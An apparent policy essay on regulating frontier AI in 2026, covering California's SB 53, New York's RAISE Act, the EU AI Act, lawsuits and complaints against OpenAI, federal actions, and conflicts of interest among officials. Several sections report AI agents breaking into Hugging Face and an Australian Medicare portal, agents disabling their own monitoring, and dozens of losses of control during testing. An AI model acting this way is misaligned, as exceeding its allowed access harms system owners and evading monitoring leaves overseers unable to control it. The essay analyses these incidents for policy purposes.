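| **Who can block a release** | Nobody | Nobody | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve it in advance |

California's least familiar requirement covers internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from models that only their own staff use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's did in 2026, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that harm.

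The EU has by far the strongest powers of the three. The Commission can demand access to a model, evaluate it, and fine a company that ignores an order to withdraw it. These powers are more like the American power to recall cars than the European system of approving cars before sale, because the model may already be on sale when the Commission acts.

The fines also differ widely. In the earlier example of two racing companies, testing became the better choice only if rushing carried an expected fine above $150 million. Exceeding that amount would take at least 151 violations under SB 53 and 51 under New York's law, even if every violation were certain to bring the maximum fine. The EU's maximum fine reaches $150 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. If the company thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of paying, its revenue would have to be $20 billion for the expected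 fine to reach that amount. The state laws therefore have to work mainly through publicity.

### The complaints against OpenAI

OpenAI faced its first complaint under SB 53 about five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, objected to the February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach the High threshold for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project said OpenAI had not put them in place.

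OpenAI replied that it had to apply these safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for whether a model could work this way, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear enough. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

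The Midas Project complained again in September, this time about a commitment whose wording was less open to interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three tiers for each of four risks, which were hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project has no category for loss of control.

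OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. Its best defence is that the two policies overlap, so it did most of the promised work under another name. That doesn't explain the missing ratings for loss of control, the danger its own agents had just demonstrated. Neither complaint appears to have led to a fine or a public finding by early December. If the state found three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million.

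The February dispute also exposes a flaw in SB 53. Vague frameworks, like vague voluntary pledges, are hard to break, so the law gives companies an incentive to write them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that companies choose their own rules and only have to follow them. A legislature could fix this by listing the tests and ratings that every framework must contain.

### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

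On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards.

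These older laws offer Bonta remedies that SB 53 lacks. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. A judge could in principle forbid certain tests until OpenAI had a secure place to run them. That would be close to the power to stop development, which no state AI law gives anyone. The fines could also be larger. Unfair-competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers could impose $250 million.

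OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. The objection has some merit, since Anthropic has confirmed that its own models broke into other companies' systems three times. But a prosecutor is free to start with the worst case, though Bonta has not yet proved his. The suit began four months after the attack and could take years, so it is more useful for settling responsibility than for preventing the next incident.

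### What the federal government can do

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. A draft he cancelled in May, reportedly after objections from Musk and others, had allowed up to 90 days. The signed order tells agencies to develop tests of models' hacking ability and creates a clearinghouse where officials and companies can share information about software flaws and fix them. It also rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*.

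A company can therefore refuse the review without penalty. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already been submitting models to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. No law required xAI to do this, which is a point in Musk's favour.

The order gave officials 60 days to write a framework for the reviews. On 4 August they went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but they had no plans to publish it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules". Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, as Hassabis wants his standards body to do, but that reason does not apply to the definition of a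 covered model or to what happens when one fails. Unless those are public, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike.

In June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which Forlini says effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company on security before the models became available again. Export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. A developer with millions of online customers can't easily check everyone's citizenship, which may be why export controls could work as a ban on sales.

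Officials then worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted this as the second time that summer that Washington had restricted or delayed a frontier model, but named no legal power for doing so. OpenAI probably agreed to cooperate. But consent is less voluntary when a competitor has just lost its two best products, whether because it refused or failed to satisfy the same officials or simply because they were worried.

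CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations, reportedly asking about safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported later that month that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

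| Federal measure | Basis | What a company risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Review under the June order | Consent | Nothing |
| Unpublished testing framework | Consent | Nothing stated |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Legal power | Fines, or prison for deliberate breaches |
| Work with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 | Apparently consent | Unclear, perhaps export controls |
| FTC subpoenas | Legal power | A court order to comply |

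The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can pursue a developer that lies about its safeguards. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company violates it. Like SB 53, a ban on deception is hardest on companies that make specific promises. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a developer that said nothing about safety, although it could still call a practice unfair if it seriously harmed consumers.

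The federal government has thus blocked models using a power that Congress did not design for AI safety. The testing process built for that purpose has no power to block them. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the FAA, with the power from its first day to stop a release. Altman prefers a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) noted that a comprehensive bill is before Congress but has not passed, even though OpenAI and Anthropic support it. The separate FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed private verifiers, is also still a bill.

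### Who "all orgs" would be

In a 2020 post, Musk called for regulating "all orgs developing advanced AI". To turn that into law, a legislature needs a test for which companies the rules cover. The main options are to base the test on the computing power used to train a model, the company's size or spending, or what the model can do.

California and New York first consider how much computing power was used to train a model. This is useful because a developer can count operations during training, before anyone knows how the model will behave. The weakness of this measure became obvious on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

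A model below that threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, so Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report on it, even if it were the most capable model in the world. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful developer could stop. Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A regulator that relied on them could have wrongly classified models as frontier models, and only the developer would have known about the error.

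The line also moves in the wrong direction over time. Suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor *g* each year. A capability that takes *C* operations today will then take

*C* / *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put *g* at about six in 2025. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year. It will fall below the EU's lower line of 10²⁵ in about 15 months. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies will cross either line with models that are no longer near the frontier. A fixed threshold ends up covering ordinary developers and missing dangerous ones.

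Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) anticipated this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their example was o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Much of o1's ability came from reinforcement learning and from extra computing while it worked on an answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding, but its training almost certainly used too little computing power for SB 1047 to cover it.

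Counting the operations is also harder than it sounds. Lawmakers must decide whether to include the computing power that one model used to generate training data for another, or the power used in a failed training run. They must also decide whether a more efficient model designed by a large one counts as large. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit these rules by keeping models just under the threshold.

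They would regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. A company can't disguise its total spending as easily as it can redesign one model. The rules could then cover everything the company does, including how it guards its algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. (Ball later worked on science policy at the White House and has since joined OpenAI, which any sensible spending threshold would cover.)

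Revenue, which California and New York use as their second test, is a poorer measure. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion when it had no product to sell. A developer like that could train a very dangerous model and have almost no obligations to the state because its revenue would be near zero. A test based on spending would identify it.

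A capability threshold comes closest to what the public cares about, and Hassabis proposed one for his standards body. But an official can apply it only after testing the model, and dangerous abilities can appear during training. Experts also disagree about which test results should cause alarm. The measures work better in combination. Annual spending could determine which companies must allow inspections and report incidents, and test results could determine which of their models need stronger safeguards. The EU already does a little of this, since the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below 10²⁵ operations because of its abilities or number of users.

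Tesla, the one company Musk named, is probably not covered by any of the three laws, because they apply to models that can do a wide range of tasks and Tesla's driving software mainly does one. The laws do cover xAI, provided it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. xAI is part of SpaceX, whose AI revenue in a single quarter was about five times California's annual revenue threshold.

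### Open-weight, foreign and military developers

SB 53 places the same duties on developers whether or not they publish their models' weights. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, unless their models are powerful enough for the stricter duties. Once a model is released, others can retrain it, but in Europe they generally take on a developer's duties only if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. Removing an open model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that. Ordinary criminal law still applies to anyone who misuses the result, but no AI regulator would hear about it beforehand.

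Governments can compel foreign developers that want customers in their jurisdiction. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The EU requires most foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe. A Chinese company that sells access to its model in Paris has sales to lose, but one that posts the weights online and sells nothing there can ignore a fine. This gap matters because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

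Armed forces are the largest omission. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and an American state has no authority over the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each won Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million, so a company can develop a model under one set of rules and then adapt it for an exempt customer. Similarly, the FAA certifies airliners, while the military certifies its own aircraft. Regulating "all orgs" in the full sense would require governments to set rules for themselves and agree on treaties to cover the rest.

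### What a duty to report would change

The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of OpenAI's agents, according to Bonta's complaint. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Even then, SB 53, California's flagship AI safety law, did not require a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state said the attack fell below the law's threshold.

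The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. Stolen weights or a loss of control generally count only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, which the state's whistleblower rules also cover. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Fortune (2026). The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and does not occur in a test designed to provoke it. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had disabled their monitoring, which comes closer to that description than the Hugging Face attack does.

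An incident in Australia shows the drawback of a high threshold. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. Until then, officials could not check what the agent had seen or fix the vulnerability it had used. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

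Such a delay can occur because the developer takes time to notice the breach, to understand it, or to tell anyone. A reporting deadline shortens only the last stage, because it runs from when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI's engineers needed about two months to understand the unauthorised traffic they had noticed in May. A 15-day rule would not have shortened that stage, but it would have greatly reduced any delay afterwards. To shorten the first two stages, a law would also have to require monitoring.

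A reporting law would also have to say who receives the report. SB 53 sends reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no duty to notify the Australian government. A victim that doesn't know about a breach can't protect itself or warn its citizens, so the first report should go to the system's owner.

The total number of incidents took even longer to come out. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Fortune. Bonta writes in the complaint that the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The two counts may use different definitions, but the state learned the larger figure only by investigating. According to Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and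 told reporters that it had withheld details of dozens of incidents. OpenAI says it has published detailed technical reports and engaged constructively with his office.

A better rule could follow NHTSA's crash-reporting order, which applies whether or not the software was to blame. A developer could report every case in which a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, even if no one was hurt. If each of 80 reports took 40 hours to prepare, which is a generous guess, the total would be 3,200 hours, less than two people's work for a year.

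Companies might then avoid looking for incidents, since they only have to report the ones they find. Aviation reduced this problem in the 1970s by having pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and by sparing many of them penalties for honest mistakes. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records for a similar reason, and the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

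In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune added that the company wanted the law to require more than reporting. OpenAI may have learned from the attack, and it may also prefer stricter rules that apply to Anthropic and Google as well, rather than face a lawsuit aimed only at itself. Either motive would explain the request, which is a good one.

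### The case against compulsion

Governments know much less about frontier models than the companies that build them do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American agencies lack technical expertise and the capacity to regulate, so a broad law could waste their attention on harmless models. An uninformed regulator is dangerous because it can forbid something safe or approve something it doesn't understand.

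A government's expertise depends partly on whether it chooses to pay for it. Britain's AI Security Institute has recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and tests models before release, though it has no power to compel a developer. Hiring is harder when laboratories pay more. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, while two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials also need less expertise to run a reporting system than a licensing one, because they only have to read the reports and notice patterns, and they learn about the technology as they do. The objection that officials lack expertise is strongest when an agency would get a veto before it has any testers.

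Rules also become outdated, as the computing thresholds have. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to its definitions every year, and the European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, but these updates may still arrive late. A law that states a general duty, such as notifying victims when an agent has entered their computers, will last longer than one that specifies a number of computing operations.

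The cost to small companies is a better argument against some laws than others. Axios reported that critics fear certification would favor OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already have the lawyers and security teams, and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and the RAISE Act removes most of this concern for those laws. A future licensing system could still hurt even exempt start-ups if customers bought only licensed models. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by charging fees in proportion to revenue and by publishing the standards used in the tests, which the White House has so far declined to publish.

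Concern about foreign competition persuaded Trump to cancel the first version of his order. If American laboratories lead Chinese ones by only a few months, a 30-day review uses up a noticeable part of that lead. But the developer can keep improving the model and using it internally while officials test it, so it mainly loses a month of sales. A rule that applies to every model sold in a country also delays foreign developers' sales there by a month.

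A review that leaves internal work alone, however, does nothing about accidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. A government that wanted to prevent those would have to inspect or halt the research, and the worry about foreign rivals would then be much more justified. Reporting duties avoid most of this conflict because they take little time and slow nobody down. But a country that alone adopted the power to stop training runs would be accepting some loss of ground to rivals in exchange for safety.

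## Officials with ties to AI companies or grievances against them

A government that can stop a training run has to give that power to specific officials. Some will own shares in an AI company, hope to work for one, or dislike someone who runs one. The principle that no one should judge their own case applies to these officials too.

### How a regulator comes to serve an industry

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He reasoned that an industry has more motive than the public to pay attention to the rules that govern it. Suppose a weaker testing rule saves six AI developers $100 million each and costs the public $600 million, or less than $5 for each of about 130 million American households. Every developer will pay for lobbyists, but no household will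 spend an afternoon studying the rule to save $5. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can help with both.

Stigler tested this on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. He found higher limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the average rail journey was long, which meant trucks competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore replace the train.

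ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, ran an appreciation of Stigler's article that lists five weaknesses, starting with the complaint that he "overclaims". Organised industries often get the regulation they want, but not always. Stigler pointed out that the US airline regulator had not let in one new major carrier since 1938. Seven years after he wrote, Congress began to abolish that regulator's control of routes and fares, over the objections of most airlines.

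*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) distinguishes influence through officials' material self-interest from influence through a shared outlook. Self-interest includes an agency's budget and an official's hope of a better-paid job in the industry. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and seems to have attracted banks by promising lax regulation. A shared outlook can influence officials without any payment. According to a ProMarket summary of Kwak's work, regulators lean towards the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, who have higher status, or whom they know socially.

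Regulatory capture is hard to prove. Under the definition Kwak uses, the industry must have deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest. A bad outcome is not enough to prove this, because a sensible policy can turn out badly, and people disagree about what the public interest was at the time.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting as a way companies influence policy, for example by persuading officials that regulation would let China win. They named direct lobbying in 13 interviews and the funding of academic research in 10. Only four experts thought donations and gifts were already important.

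Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence they had. They mostly feared rules that were too weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, the danger that opponents of regulation usually raise. The interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the AI bills and election spending, and they record what well-placed people believed rather than what lobbying achieved.

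*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and identifies 249 examples in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation, which can be true of a particular rule. The count shows that companies use these tactics, but not how often the tactics succeed.

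Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for a more specific tactic, in which companies swamp an agency with technical evidence that it cannot check. They analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities, public bodies, civil-society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. This is evidence against capture through public comments, but the study did not cover private channels, such as the telephone calls that technology executives reportedly made to President Trump in May 2026.

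A shared outlook with the industry is the hardest influence to measure. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a series of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Senators had good reason to invite people who knew the technology, but an official who hears mostly from developers may adopt their view of the problem without noticing.

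### Musk's months in government

Musk joined the Trump administration in January 2025 and led its cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), until the end of May. The White House classified him as a *special government employee*, a status for temporary advisers who work no more than 130 days a year. This exempted him from some disclosure rules for full-time officials. Earlier presidents had used the status loosely too. President Biden used it twice for a senior communications adviser, according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk shielded by ethics loophole as Trump ‘special government employee’*.

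Musk did not have to sell his companies, but a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, still applied to him. It forbids officials to take part in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. An official with such an interest can sell it, stay out of the matter (*recusal*), or obtain a waiver. A waiver normally requires a finding that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. Representatives Raskin and Ross argued in a letter that nobody could credibly make that finding about Musk's interests.

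In practice, Musk regulated his own conflicts of interest. Fortune (2025) put his companies' government work at about $15.4 billion over a decade and reported that Musk himself would decide when to step aside. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under President George W. Bush, doubted that an ethics lawyer was following Musk around to check, according to Washington Technology's *Musk’s role as ‘special government employee’ raises ethics questions* (2025). Only the Justice Department can prosecute a breach, and it answered to Trump, who had appointed Musk. Roll Call's *Musk conflict complaints appear moot with Trump in charge* (2025) reported that ethics experts did not expect an independent body to resolve complaints against Musk. The White House replied that Trump would not allow conflicts.

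NHTSA was the agency that mattered most for Tesla. In February 2025 the administration dismissed about 4% of NHTSA's roughly 800 staff. *The Washington Post* reported that these included three of about seven people in the office that dealt with automated driving. Many more employees then resigned under government-wide incentives, and Reuters reported that the agency was on course to lose over a quarter of its workforce.

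That office may have lost staff because it was new. The first dismissals across the government fell mainly on recent hires, who have weaker job protection, and NHTSA had created the office only in 2023. There is no public evidence that Musk chose these employees for dismissal or intervened in a Tesla case. NHTSA also kept pursuing Tesla after the cuts. It opened the audit of late crash reports and the investigation into cars that ran red lights, and it upgraded the case on poor visibility.

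Musk had a conflict of interest because he led a programme that cut staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) while it was investigating Tesla. If the cuts helped Tesla, they most likely did so by causing delay, since a smaller staff takes longer to read records and close cases. This can't be confirmed, because nobody can observe how fast NHTSA would have worked with its former staff. A rule, enforced by someone else, that kept Musk out of all decisions about his regulators' budgets and staffing would have avoided the question of whether his role helped Tesla.

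### David Sacks and his waivers

David Sacks was also a special government employee while he advised Trump. Unlike Musk, he received waivers that the White House published, one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June. According to the first, Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, had sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments, at least $85 million of which was his. He had also sold or begun to sell most of the AI holdings that might raise a concern, according to the second.

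In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies might help. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger", and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. The count alone does not show whether he had a serious conflict of interest, because hundreds of technology companies use AI in some way. The public filings also did not give the value of each remaining stake, so readers could not tell whether the total was trivial relative to his wealth.

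A waiver makes it legal for an official to take part in a decision despite a financial interest, but it doesn't remove that interest. In this case, the president's own lawyers judged whether the interest mattered. The official's opposition to licensing AI models could reflect an investor's interest in AI companies, a long-standing distrust of regulation, or both, and his record doesn't establish which weighed more. He has since joined the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

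### Election money and the bill Anthropic circulated

AI companies and their investors also try to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

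The two sides want different laws, so neither can easily win over the whole legislature with money. But voters who distrust both have no comparable fund, and a politician who depends on Anthropic's allies may still hesitate to vote for a rule that Anthropic dislikes.

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which the company had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, with the same thresholds as California's laws. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, and no other agency could suspend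 a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act and found it weaker. His main objections were these:

- Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no standards to meet. Charlie Bullock of the legal institute LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
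- A judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the draft did not mention the harm of letting the model go ahead.
- The bill would override state laws on frontier AI, but the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Only Congress could strengthen the rules.

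Hashim praised other parts of the draft, including the provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. The weak blocking power is still striking, because Amodei had publicly called for an agency that could stop a release from its first day. Under the draft, the government could have halted OpenAI's models after the Hugging Face break-in only if it persuaded a judge that a far more damaging attack was imminent.

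Anthropic at first defended its draft bill, and a spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said that officials had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some of what the company wants in law, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

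On 7 December, Amodei wrote that his team had exceeded its task and that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that he also took responsibility for the mistakes in the post. As an example of what he does when he is serious about a bill, he wrote that for SB 1047 in 2024 he had drafted alternative structures, written most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor. He added that Anthropic had since helped pass the country's strongest AI law, in Illinois, and had pushed for laws stricter than SB 53 in five other states.

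Many readers were angry that a chief executive had designed laws for his own industry. But his state lobbying sought stricter rules than his company already faced, which is unusual in cases of capture by a single firm. Legislators need technical help, and companies will always offer it. The problem with the federal draft was that the public saw it only through a leak. If Anthropic had published the draft when it went to Congress, critics could have found the same faults before any office used it as a starting point.

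Hashim offers another explanation for the strict limits on government: Anthropic had become the target of a "capricious executive branch" and wanted to protect itself. Anthropic did have some reason to fear the executive branch.

### When officials dislike a company or its head

On 10 October 2024 the California Coastal Commission, a state body that protects the shoreline, voted 6 to 4 against a military plan to let Elon Musk's SpaceX launch 50 rockets a year from Vandenberg, up from 36. Some commissioners brought up Musk's politics. The chair, Caryl Hart, said he had "aggressively injected himself into the presidential race".

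The commission also had a reason within its remit. Most of the launches carried SpaceX's own Starlink satellites, so members doubted that the launches counted as military activity, which needs no state permit. SpaceX sued within days, claiming that the commission was punishing Musk for his political speech, and Governor Newsom publicly sided with Musk. The vote did not stop the launches, because the military can proceed despite the commission's objection. This made it harder for SpaceX to show that the vote had harmed the company.

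American courts have a test for mixed motives like these. Since *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), a person who shows that protected speech was a substantial reason for an official decision generally wins unless the government proves it would have made the same decision anyway. The commissioners would have had a much stronger case if they had never mentioned the election. The commission objected again in August 2025, to a larger increase in launches, which suggests that its environmental and legal doubts were real but can't show what decided a 6 to 4 vote ten months earlier.

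Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had far higher stakes. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use its models without restriction. It wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Hegseth also announced that no organisation doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even outside defence contracts. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* judged that this exceeded his authority, and noted that no other AI company, Chinese ones included, had faced an equivalent sanction. (The center's director advises xAI, so he had no commercial reason to defend Anthropic.)

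The Pentagon is entitled to choose its suppliers, and a commander has good reason to avoid software whose maker can forbid some of its uses. But the Pentagon could have simply cancelled the contract. Trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers looks much more like punishment. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, agreed and temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, which left Anthropic's position uncertain.

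The export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market came only months later. The timing raises suspicion, but the government also restricted or delayed an OpenAI model that summer, which suggests that officials were worried about hacking in general. Unless the government explains each decision, a company in a dispute with it can't know whether a restriction is meant as regulation or as punishment.

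### Who can run an AI testing agency

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, which makes it hard for a government to find qualified officials who hold neither loyalties nor grudges. The Commerce Department faced this problem in April 2026 when it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests unreleased models. He was out of the job within days. According to MeriTalk's summary of a *Washington Post* report, the White House had realised that he used to work for Anthropic.

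The department gave no such reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that an official told The Daily Signal the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of the centre's parent agency took over temporarily.

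Burns's past job created a conflict of interest, but federal ethics rules already address such conflicts by normally keeping officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year. Recusal would have been awkward, because CAISI works with only a handful of developers and its director would have had no say over one of the most important. But a deputy could have handled Anthropic's models while Burns supervised the rest. Ethics rules are fair only if they apply equally whichever company an official comes from. If the *Post* is right, the administration disqualified Burns for having worked at a company it was fighting, after granting a waiver for the financial interests of an adviser whose views it shared.

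### What the usual remedies can fix

Governments have long experience with conflicted officials. Most of their remedies deal with either stakes or grievances, and few deal with both.

| Remedy | Against a financial stake | Against a grievance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Removes it | No effect | Leaves friendships and job prospects |
| Recusal | Works if someone else enforces it | Works only if the official admits bias | Leaves little to do when there are few companies |
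| Cooling-off period before joining industry | Makes a future job less tempting | No effect | Deters recruits |
| Fixed term | Little effect | Protects an official who refuses to carry out someone else's vendetta | Presidents can now ignore most of them |
| Funding outside the yearly budget | Helps if no company can withhold it | Stops politicians from starving the agency | Makes the agency less accountable |
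| Published reasons | Makes favours easier to spot | Makes grudges easier to spot | Officials can write a respectable excuse |
| Appeal to a court | Rarely helps, as few people can sue over leniency | Strong | Slow |

Divestment is the most reliable remedy when an official owns a stake in an AI company, but it is expensive for the people an AI agency wants to hire. US law lets regular officials postpone capital-gains tax when they sell assets to comply with ethics rules, but it excludes special government employees. Including them would cost little and would remove one excuse for a waiver.

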